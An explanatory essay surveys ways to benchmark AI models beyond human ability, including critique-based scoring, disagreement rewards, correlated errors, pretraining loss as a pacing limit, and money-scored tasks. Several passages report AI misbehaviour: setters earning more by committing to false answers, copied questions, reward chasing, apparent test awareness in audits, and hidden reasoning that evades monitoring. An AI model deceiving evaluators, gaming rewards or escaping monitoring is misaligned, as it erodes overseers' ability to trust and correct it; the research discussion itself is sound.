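Showing that an answer is wrong is often easier than showing that it is right. A mathematician who can't verify a 50-page proof may still be able to confirm that a certain number is a counterexample to one of its steps. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this difference in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. Their method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, counts an answer as correct if no critic proves a specific error in it.

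In the method's first stage, the setter writes a question and its own answer, and all the other models look for faults in them. A single proven fault removes the question. In the second stage, a solver attempts the question. If the solver gives up, the setter wins. If the solver answers, the setter must either accept the answer, in which case the solver wins, or make a specific claim against it.

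The critic can make three kinds of claim:

- An incorrectness claim identifies an error, such as a false step, and gives evidence for it.
- An obscurity claim identifies a gap that prevents anyone from checking the answer in a reasonable time. Without this rule, a solver could win by being too vague to refute.
- An ill-posedness claim identifies a fault in the question, such as two readings that lead to different answers.

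The setter wins if it proves either of the first two claims against the solver's answer. If the question is proven to be ill-posed, it is removed and nobody wins.

The two models can debate a claim for up to five turns each, and then the other models vote on it. If those models disagree, a person reads the claim, the evidence and the debate, and rules on that claim alone. For example, the person might have to decide whether a counterexample refutes a lemma, but not whether the rest of the proof is sound.

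Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model had up to five attempts to write a valid question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a possible total of 352 questions. The four strongest models succeeded in every area, while GPT-3.5 succeeded in only eight. Each of the 271 valid questions was then given to the seven models that had not written it, which produced 1,897 results for the ranking. People with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science spent about 90 hours judging disputed claims.

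The models' ratings as solvers had a rank correlation of 0.85 with their scores on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. This is less impressive than it sounds, because four of the models scored between 89% and 96% on AIME and the other four between 6% and 20%. Ranking the strong four above the weak four, and ordering each group at random, would give a correlation of 0.76 on average.

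The method barely separated the strong models. They made 528 attempts at each other's questions and failed only 19 times, 15 of them on questions by GPT-5.2. Like the Token Games, this test was already close to saturated for the top models when it came out. The first stage also doesn't stop a setter from basing a question on a secret, since a setter that already has the factors of a large number can answer its own question flawlessly.

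### Weak judges and strong models

Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with each of the eight models in turn to test whether the method could work for models that surpass people. The rankings barely changed, with rank correlations between 0.98 and 1. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human verdict on 57 of 61 claims, two more than GPT-5.2. On their project page, they conclude informally that if GPT-3.5 can benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models.

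The stable rankings are weak evidence for this. People had settled only those 61 claims, and the ranking rests on 1,897 results, so even a poor judge could have changed it little. The agreement on individual claims is better evidence. GPT-3.5 solves about 6% of AIME problems and GPT-5.2 about 95%, so a judge can apparently recognise a specific error in work far beyond its own ability.

But judges had instructions to treat a concession by the defending model as proof that the critic was right, so whenever the stronger model admitted its mistake, GPT-3.5 could reach the correct verdict without following the mathematics. Nobody had trained the models to mislead the judge, and a superhuman model that was trying to win might never concede. Human verdicts were also the standard of comparison, so people could settle all 61 claims. The experiment therefore can't show how well people would judge claims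 that are beyond them.

Most answers never reached a judge. In 1,201 of the solvers' 1,226 wins, the setter had accepted the answer. If the setter overlooks an error or makes the same one, the wrong answer counts as correct. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that an answer that survives current critics may fail against later ones. They also warn against using the method in fields where errors have no short proof, such as ethics and policy analysis, which are among the fields that worry Manheim.

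### Rewarding disagreement

*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes SepaRank, a method that uses no judge. A setter asks a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. Each solver on a panel then states the probability that the committed answer is yes. The setter's reward is four times the variance of these probabilities, so it is highest when the question splits the panel into two confident camps.

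Suppose five solvers report 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5, and the squared distances from it are 0.16, 0.16, 0, 0.16 and 0.16. Their average, the variance, is 0.128, and the setter earns 4 × 0.128 = 0.512. If all five report the same number, whether 0.5 or 0.9, the variance is zero and the setter earns nothing.

Solvers try to keep their Brier loss low. This is the squared error of a stated probability:

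Brier loss = (p − y)²

Here p is the reported probability of yes, and y is 1 if the committed answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A solver that reports 0.9 loses 0.01 if the answer is yes and 0.81 if it is no. A solver minimises its expected loss by reporting the probability it actually assigns to yes. If that probability is 70%, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

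Together, the two rules remove the reward for questions like "What number am I thinking of?" A yes-or-no version might ask whether the setter's number is odd. Sensible solvers all report a probability of 0.5, so they agree and the setter gets no reward. The same applies to a question about the hidden factors of a large number.

This defence fails if some solvers are overconfident. If four report 0.5 and the fifth guesses and reports 1, the setter earns 0.16 for a question that tests only the fifth solver's overconfidence. The experiment included one such solver, GPT-4o mini. According to *how to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, the team's own summary, it favoured the wrong answer 40% of the time but stayed confident. Its average loss was 0.388, compared with the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5.

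Han and colleagues tested 11 models on two kinds of question. In one, the setter wrote a Python program and the solvers had to predict its committed output without running the code. In the other, the setter asked a question in English, such as whether France shares a land border with Brazil (it does, through French Guiana). Each kind had ten games of 20 rounds, with five solvers on each panel. To save money, they ran all the models with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. Every five rounds, the system made the better-scoring models more likely to be chosen for the panel, so that setters would have more reason to look for differences among the strongest models.

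A model's overall score gives equal weight to its results as setter and as solver. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places with both kinds of question, and GPT-4o mini came last. GPT-5.5's lead was statistically significant with programs but not with English questions. The scores correlated at 0.91 with GPQA Diamond and 0.90 with Humanity's Last Exam, but these figures are imprecise because they come from only 11 models.

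### Lying, copying and explaining

In these games the setter's committed answer counts as correct even when it is false. A solver that correctly finds that a program returns 1 is marked wrong if the setter committed to 0. Setters committed to the true output 87% of the time, but false commitments earned 2.4 times as much. Han and colleagues suggest that false commitments split the panel between solvers that trust the code and solvers that expect a false answer. GPT-5.5 won and also made false commitments most often, at a rate of 41% according to the newsletter arxiviq.

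Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, put comments in 92% of its programs, often explaining the calculation step by step, and 97.5% of its commitments were true. The solvers therefore tended to agree, and it earned very little as a setter. It had the third-lowest Brier loss but came only fifth overall with programs. A customer would probably count clear, honest code as a strength.

A simple remedy for programs is to run the code and score the solvers against the real output, as SKATE does. Solvers would then have no reason to anticipate a lie. English questions have no output to check against, which is the reason for having a method without a judge.

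Without an outside check, the solver has to predict what the setter will say. In a further trial with more reasoning, one setter asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to no. Qwen 3.7-Max decided that this setter was unpredictable and reported 0.5 from then on. Kimi K2.7 noticed that another setter always committed to yes on questions about the current year, and reported 1 regardless of the year in the question. Han and colleagues regard insight into other agents as part of what they want to measure, but a model could have this skill without knowing much about the subject of the question.

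The record of past rounds was public, so models could also earn rewards by copying questions that had worked. The share of duplicates among the English questions rose from 3% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five.

### When models share an error

If two models give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, but their disagreement doesn't show which. SepaRank settles this by treating the setter's answer as correct. Suppose the true answer to a question is no, but the setter's answer is yes. Four of the five solvers report a probability of 0.95 for yes, and the fifth reports 0.05. The setter earns about 0.52, the four mistaken solvers lose 0.0025 each, and the fifth, which was right, loses 0.90. SepaRank could therefore penalise a stronger model on the questions that only it answers correctly.

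Critique-Resilient Benchmarking handles this case better if the error has a short proof. In the first stage, the fifth model could prove that the setter's answer is wrong and have the question removed. It would neither gain nor lose points for this.

If every model makes the same mistake, the ranking may still hold, because the mistake affects all their scores equally. But conclusions about how good the models are become less reliable, because five solvers agreeing on a wrong answer look the same as five agreeing on an easy correct one.

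Such agreement is common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree.

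Kohli estimates how many independent judges the panel is worth from the average correlation between two models' errors, which was 0.391:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

The same thing happens in an expert field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but nobody could have known which answer was correct without an answer key.

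SepaRank relies on stated probabilities, which are no more independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, while the figure among people is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Better models may make the problem worse, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

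Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula. If two models wrongly accept fractions p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the fraction that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time if their errors are independent and 9.8% of the time if the correlation is 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 only reduces this to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues measured these two correlations within and between model families, respectively, when they used one type of probe to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. The rate of shared false acceptance was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With another type of probe,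 the rate was slightly higher between families than within them.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. Counting these cases gives a minimum for the number of shared errors. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because neither model contradicts itself.

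Disagreement between models is a good way to find questions that deserve a closer look, but it doesn't show which answer is correct. Without an outside check, a score based on disagreement measures how a model's answers compare with those of other models, which may share the same errors.

### Other ways to do without an answer key

Peer prediction, a method from economics, rewards an answer for helping to predict other people's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models. A weak model, called the expert, estimates the probability of model B's answer before and after seeing model A's. If the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.6, A earns ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can also guess how others will get it wrong, but someone who doesn't can't predict a better answer.

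The expert doesn't have to solve the problem itself. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues also prove that honest answers are the best strategy when everyone else is honest and all the models start from the same beliefs about how answers are related. If those beliefs differ, the result still holds approximately when the pool is large and varied enough. But an honest answer can be false, because the model may believe something false. If most of the pool shares a misconception, an answer that repeats it may predict the others very well.

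*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) avoids the problem by starting from the answer. A fairly weak model, the examiner, composes a rule and uses it to produce a sequence, which stronger models then try to continue. For example, "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" follows the Mediterranean coast clockwise, so Albania comes next. The examiner keeps a puzzle only if it finds no comparably simple rule that fits the same terms but continues differently. This makes the puzzles fairer than planted random numbers, because a solver can in principle work out the rule from the terms shown.

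The difficulty of a puzzle, measured in bits, depends on how long the rule is and how many steps it takes to apply. Each extra bit doubles the estimated work of searching for the rule. Across twelve models, success fell as difficulty rose (rank correlation −0.79), and the hardest puzzles were about 190 bits beyond the ability of the strongest model. An examiner can therefore set and mark puzzles that no current model or person can solve. However, the method works only for problems that someone can build backwards from a known solution. It does not work for hard legal questions, for example, because nobody can write one by starting from the correct interpretation of the law.

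## The case for compression

Ordinary text can be used to test a model's predictions because it already contains the correct next word. Anyone can hide the next word of a contract, record the probability that the model gives to each candidate, and check those probabilities against the actual word, even though lawyers may be unable to judge the model's reading of the contract. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a computer needs to store that text with the model's help, so the length of the compressed file can serve as the score. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers should use this measure to compare their models and to set shared safety standards.

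### Why prediction and compression are one task

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. To save space, a code should use few bits for tokens that the model expects and more for tokens that it doesn't. The ideal length for a piece of text with probability p is

−log₂(p) bits

A token with probability 1/2 therefore costs 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 costs 3.

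Arithmetic coding comes very close to this length. Suppose the three tokens of a short text have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The encoder starts with the range from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the half that belongs to the actual first token, divides that half among the possible second tokens in the same way, and keeps the quarter of it that belongs to the actual second token. After the third token, the remaining range is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64 wide, and the encoder needs about 6 bits to store a number that identifies it. The decoder runs the same model, divides the range in the same way, and reads off the tokens from the stored number. Rounding adds at most two bits to the whole file, even if the text is a million tokens long.

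Conversely, a compressor that stores a text in L bits in effect gives it a probability of about 2^(−L), so anyone who makes the file shorter has found a better way to predict the text.

OpenAI reports log-perplexity, also called loss, which is a model's average surprise per token. The file size depends on whether the unit is the bit or the nat, which is based on natural logarithms. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that OpenAI's chart shows the average of −ln(p), so the unit is the nat, or 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.443 bits. GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99. Storing a million tokens with its help would take

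1,000,000 × 0.99 × 1.443 / 8 ≈ 179,000 bytes

or 179 kilobytes. At a loss of 0.76, which OpenAI's models reached in 2026, the file shrinks to 137 kilobytes. Perplexity itself is e raised to the power of the loss. It falls from 2.7 to 2.1, which means that the average token has become about as hard to predict as a choice between 2.1 equally likely options.

### Whether the program counts

The Hutter Prize, which the AI researcher Marcus Hutter founded in 2006, pays people who compress a fixed file better than anyone has before. The file is now the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia. An entry's score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it, and the program must run on a single processor core in about two days. In 2024 Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set a record of 110.8 million bytes, or 0.89 bits per byte of the original.

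The size of the program has to count because everyone has the file, and an entrant could otherwise put the whole text inside the program and submit an empty file. This rule excludes large language models. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to compress the same file to 8.3% of its size, compared with 11.1% for the prize record. But the model takes up about 140 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the file.

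Loss on held-out text, which developers keep out of the training data, doesn't count the size of the model. A model of any size can compress such text only by using patterns it learned elsewhere, which is the ability evaluators want to measure, because it can't contain text it was never given. If the text leaks into the training data, the score can also reflect memorization. Chinchilla's 8.3% compression rate partly does, for example, because its training data included Wikipedia.

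### Past human level and still falling

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated how well people predict English. His subjects saw part of a passage and guessed the next letter until they were right. With 100 letters of context, their first guess was right about 80% of the time. Shannon calculated from the number of guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The range is wide because guesses show which letter a person thinks is most likely but not how sure they are. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King measured this by having people bet on the next letter, and got about 1.3 bits.

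The Hutter Prize record of 0.89 bits is lower than this, but the comparison is unfair because the Wikipedia file is full of repetitive formatting codes, while Shannon used only letters and spaces. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, giving people and models the same web text. People guessed the next token correctly about 30% of the time, and GPT-3 did 49% of the time. A model with only 125 million parameters, tiny even in 2022, beat nearly every participant. People also did worse than small models in a second experiment, which estimated perplexity. The participants had little practice, and tokens are often odd fragments of words, so trained people might do somewhat better.

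Those small models could not do most office work or hold a sensible conversation for long. Beating people at prediction therefore didn't show that a model could beat them at anything else, so a human baseline is of little use on this measure. The measure itself remained useful after models passed people. The loss of OpenAI's models has since fallen from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the two companies' figures.

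Loss can detect small differences between models because every token counts as a test question. Suppose the surprise per token has a standard deviation of 2 nats. With a million independent tokens, the standard error would be 2/√1,000,000, or 0.002 nats, for one model's loss and about 0.003 for the difference between two models. The gap of 0.029 between GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model would be about ten times as large. The real error is increased by correlation between tokens in the same file, but reduced because both models predict the same tokens.

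### The floor

No model can bring the loss down to zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The average cost of a text has two parts:

loss = H + D

H is the randomness of the text itself, given everything that came before, and D is the number of extra bits needed because the model's probabilities are wrong. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. A model that gives heads a 90% probability needs 0.469 bits per toss on average, which is the lowest possible average. A model that gives heads 80% needs 0.522 bits. Further training can remove the extra 0.053 bits but not the other 0.469.

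Text has a floor for the same reason. Nobody can predict which surname a novelist will pick for a minor character, or a random password in a configuration file. Researchers don't know where the floor is and can only estimate it by extending the curve that relates loss to computing power. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.70, its models have almost reached it, but if it is 0.30, they could still improve a lot.

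Averaging hides some important differences even when the floor is far away. Suppose 100 of a million tokens are the answers to hard mathematical problems. One model gives each right answer a probability of 1%, and another can solve the problems and gives each right answer 90%. The second model's loss is lower by ln(0.90/0.01), or 4.5 nats, on each answer and by 450 nats in total. Averaged over a million tokens, the difference is 0.00045 nats per token. The ability to solve the problems may matter more than the ability to predict the rest of the file, but it would barely change the score.

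### Whether lower loss means more ability

The best-known early evidence comes from *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Yuzhen Huang and colleagues, 2024), which compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics and measured how many bits per character each model needed to store new text from the same areas. The average benchmark score rose almost in a straight line as the number of bits fell, with a correlation of about −0.95. All of those models are now old, and the line can't stay straight indefinitely, because scores can't exceed 100% and bits per character can't fall below a certain minimum.

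Ivanov's newer study, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examines 19 reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer and whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind them on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all from after the models' training data ended. Base models have only gone through pretraining, in which they learn to predict text. He then used each reasoning model's release date and its base model's loss to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The prediction accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

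But release date also mattered. Of two models with equal loss, the one released a year later would score 6.9 points higher on average. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of that improvement (6.9/13.3, or 52%) came from something other than better text prediction.

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) objects that this is the wrong kind of compression. Its argument starts from algorithmic information theory, which defines the complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that produces it. The digits of π look random, so a program that only counts frequencies needs log₂(10), or 3.32, bits for each one, and a million digits take 415 kilobytes. A program that calculates π takes well under a kilobyte. The paper argues that intelligence is the ability to find such short programs, and that statistical prediction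 is a poor substitute.

No method can always find the shortest program, so the test approximates it by running a very large number of small programs and recording which strings they produce. In one experiment, three models built to forecast time series had to predict the last digit of binary sequences that a short program can produce. Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50%, the rate expected from random guessing. In another, language models had to write a formula or program for number sequences. As the sequences got more complex, the models' answers got longer, and eventually some models just printed the sequence.

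These results are better evidence about particular models than about loss as a measure. A model that recognised the digits of π and calculated them would have a loss close to zero on them. The language models in the study include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is more than two years old, and the researchers compared them with their own method. The researchers' objection does apply to the choice of text. Ordinary code and prose contain few passages where finding a deep rule improves prediction, and those few have little effect on the average loss.

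### OpenAI's loss curve

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's 13 base models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI measured on the same held-out code from its codebase. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) reports that Pachocki associates losses below 0.8 with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. It adds that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year when, at a loss of about 0.76, solutions suddenly began to appear one after another in the staff's Slack threads.

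Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could bring a similar rush of advances in pretraining itself as soon as 2027. Some of the researchers who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining said some key ideas came from discussions with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

The forecast would be more convincing if someone had predicted the earlier thresholds. Pachocki found them by looking back at one company's models, and the model that solved the problems at 0.76 may also have had better training after pretraining. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Since Pachocki names no particular ability for the range from 0.68 to 0.70, his forecast will also be hard to disprove.

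He wants to use loss to control the pace of development. Laboratories would adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. According to 机器之心, he chose loss because it sums up broad ability in one number, saturates less easily than ordinary benchmarks, and could provide warning of abilities nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for success at tasks and may carry its own risks.

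### Why the curve bends in 2026

OpenAI's loss fell slowly for years and then began to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model. The multiple depends on how the lines are drawn, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of about 4 to 10. Ordinary scaling laws, which relate loss to resources such as computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

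At the later rate, the unreleased model's successors would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four months. Whether that rate lasts depends on why it changed. If AI tools are speeding up research, as the remarks about Codex suggest, the fall could continue or accelerate.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation, which is that OpenAI was catching up. By this account the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have combined those two years of ordinary improvements with computing power that it had not been able to use well before. On this view the steep part of the curve is a one-time recovery. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving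 it out.

Anthropic's figures give some support to this explanation. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) on December 4. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for an internal model by November, or about 0.043 a year. Anthropic's rate therefore roughly doubled, even with the unreleased model included, while OpenAI's rose sevenfold. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 and Anthropic's was not. A general speed-up in research may still have contributed, since Anthropic's curve also gets steeper.

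Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. That would help explain the recent models' results. They should lie on the same curve as the older models if they simply used far more compute, and below it if OpenAI found better methods.

Another puzzle is that composite capability indexes show no bend at the same date. In a December 5 research note summarised by Techkoll, METR's researchers suggest that benchmark scores depend both on how well the base model predicts text and on how well the finished model uses a long chain of thought. Loss doesn't measure the second skill. OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Models could therefore have improved at a steady rate, mainly through better reasoning before 2026 and more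 through better prediction since. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its research reports.

### Anthropic's objections to a limit

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to making it the basis for a limit, and his main reason is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table gives losses next to scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, as 机器之心 reports them:

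| Model | Loss on its developer's own test | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3's index score is 22 points higher than GPT-4o's. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. But the models with by far the lowest losses from each company also have the highest index scores. Loss seems to be a good guide to large differences between generations but a poor guide to differences within a generation.

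The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reaches a similar judgment in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). He points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss despite being almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining. He concludes that loss is "missing at least half the picture", but considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. He also thanks OpenAI for publishing it when doing so was somewhat against the company's interests.

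Ivanov's result gives a rough estimate of how much a cap on loss could slow progress. If progress at a fixed loss continued at 52% of the usual rate, a cap would at most halve that rate. The 95% interval runs from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov doubts that the figure would hold for the leading closed models, especially if a cap led their developers to put all their effort into other methods. He adds that halving the rate might still be worthwhile.

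Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make loss look worse than it is. Normally they want a low loss, but under a limit they would want a high one. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, train the model partly on a different objective, or neglect the format of the test text, all without making the finished product worse. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z gives a probability of zero to any text that contains one, so its loss is infinite no matter how capable it is. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a bad score costs the developer almost nothing. To get a bad score on a broad set of benchmarks, a developer would have to sell a worse product or cheat in a way that auditors are more likely to catch.

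Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to push laboratories towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. A flaw in a task's reward can teach the model to chase the reward at the expense of what people want. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models with similar later training, the larger models behaved better. The misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan treats this result as preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved well.

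There is also evidence against Kaplan's view. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more complex reasoning without writing it out, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well. He proposes to keep loss as an early warning and track other measures too, including broad capability indexes, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

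### What a shared test would need

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own text and units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. OpenAI's 0.761 and Anthropic's 0.237 therefore don't mean that Claude predicts text three times as well. Even the shapes may mislead, because the lowest possible loss can differ between two kinds of text, and a company's loss on code will fall faster if it trains more on code.

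Loss per token is not comparable between models that use different tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose one model divides a page of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and has a loss of 1.0 nats per token, while another divides it into 200 longer tokens and has a loss of 1.2. The second model has the higher loss per token, but its total loss for the page is lower, at 240 nats compared with 250. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes ranks the models correctly. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would distort the early part of the curve but not the drop in 2026.

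Choosing the text is harder. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement, because recent models train more on code and the test consists of code. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. Ivanov found that web text, code and miscellaneous text gave much the same result for open-weight models. This weakens Ord's objection but does not refute it for OpenAI's models. A shared test could report each kind of text separately. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach with 546 domains of English and code, because a low average can hide a poor fit to particular kinds of text.

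The text must also be new to every model. A company's private code is new to other companies' models, but its own models may have trained on similar files, and other companies can't use the test without seeing the code. Ivanov solved this by collecting text written after the last model's training data ended. The text then has to change every year, and one year's text may be harder to predict than another's, so evaluators have to measure the difference by testing an old model on both. If the old model needs 0.60 bits per byte on the first year's text and 0.63 on the second's, they can subtract 0.03 from every score in the second year. The correction isn't perfect, because an old model also does worse on new text that mentions people and software it has never encountered. AI now writes some of the new text, and a model probably has an advantage in predicting text written by models from its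 own family.

Evaluators would need access to the base models, but companies mostly sell the finished assistants. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees', who could bring fresh text and run the test on site. They would still depend on the company to tell them which model is the base model. The base model may also become harder to define. Kaplan warns that a developer under a limit could quietly move some of the training in text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, after the evaluators have taken their measurement.

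## The case for tests scored in money and paid work

A score in dollars shows what a model's work is worth to a customer more clearly than a drop of 0.03 nats in loss does, because people pay for work they want done. Earnings also have no natural maximum, and the same kind of accounts can record $1,000 or $1 billion. Evaluators can see from the accounts whether a pricing strategy worked without understanding why, so they don't have to be better at business than the model.

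This argument is strongest when real customers choose to spend the money, but benchmark makers can rarely arrange that. They use past jobs, simulated customers or hired judges instead, which bring back some of the limits that scoring in money was supposed to remove.

### A fixed list of jobs

In 2025, Samuel Miserendino and colleagues at OpenAI released SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of over 1,400 software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, with total pay of $1 million. A model earns the original price of every job it completes. In the coding jobs, its code has to pass tests written by engineers. In the management jobs, it has to choose among freelancers' proposals and match the original manager's choice. The Decoder reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the first models tested, completed 26.2% of the coding jobs and 44.9% of the management jobs. On the full set, it would have earned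 over $400,000.

A model can earn at most $1 million on SWE-Lancer, so the score is effectively a percentage weighted by the price of each job. Models have already achieved much of the possible improvement. The blog post *GPT-5.3-Codex* reports a score of 81.4% for that model on a subset of the coding jobs. Adding jobs would raise the maximum but not remove it, and real payouts are hard to collect in large numbers. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes a similar set of over 1,100 programming tasks, but their prices are estimates.

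### A simulated business

Andon Labs built *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test whether AI agents can stay coherent over long periods. Each step in running a vending machine is easy, but the first agents often got worse as the simulation went on. In the second version, an agent starts with $500 and runs the machine for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes some suppliers that try to exploit the agent, deliveries that can be late or fail, and customers who can demand refunds. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed.

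TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports final balances of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with $11,182. Andon Labs calculates that a good strategy could make about $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000, so Opus 5 earned less than a fifth of that.

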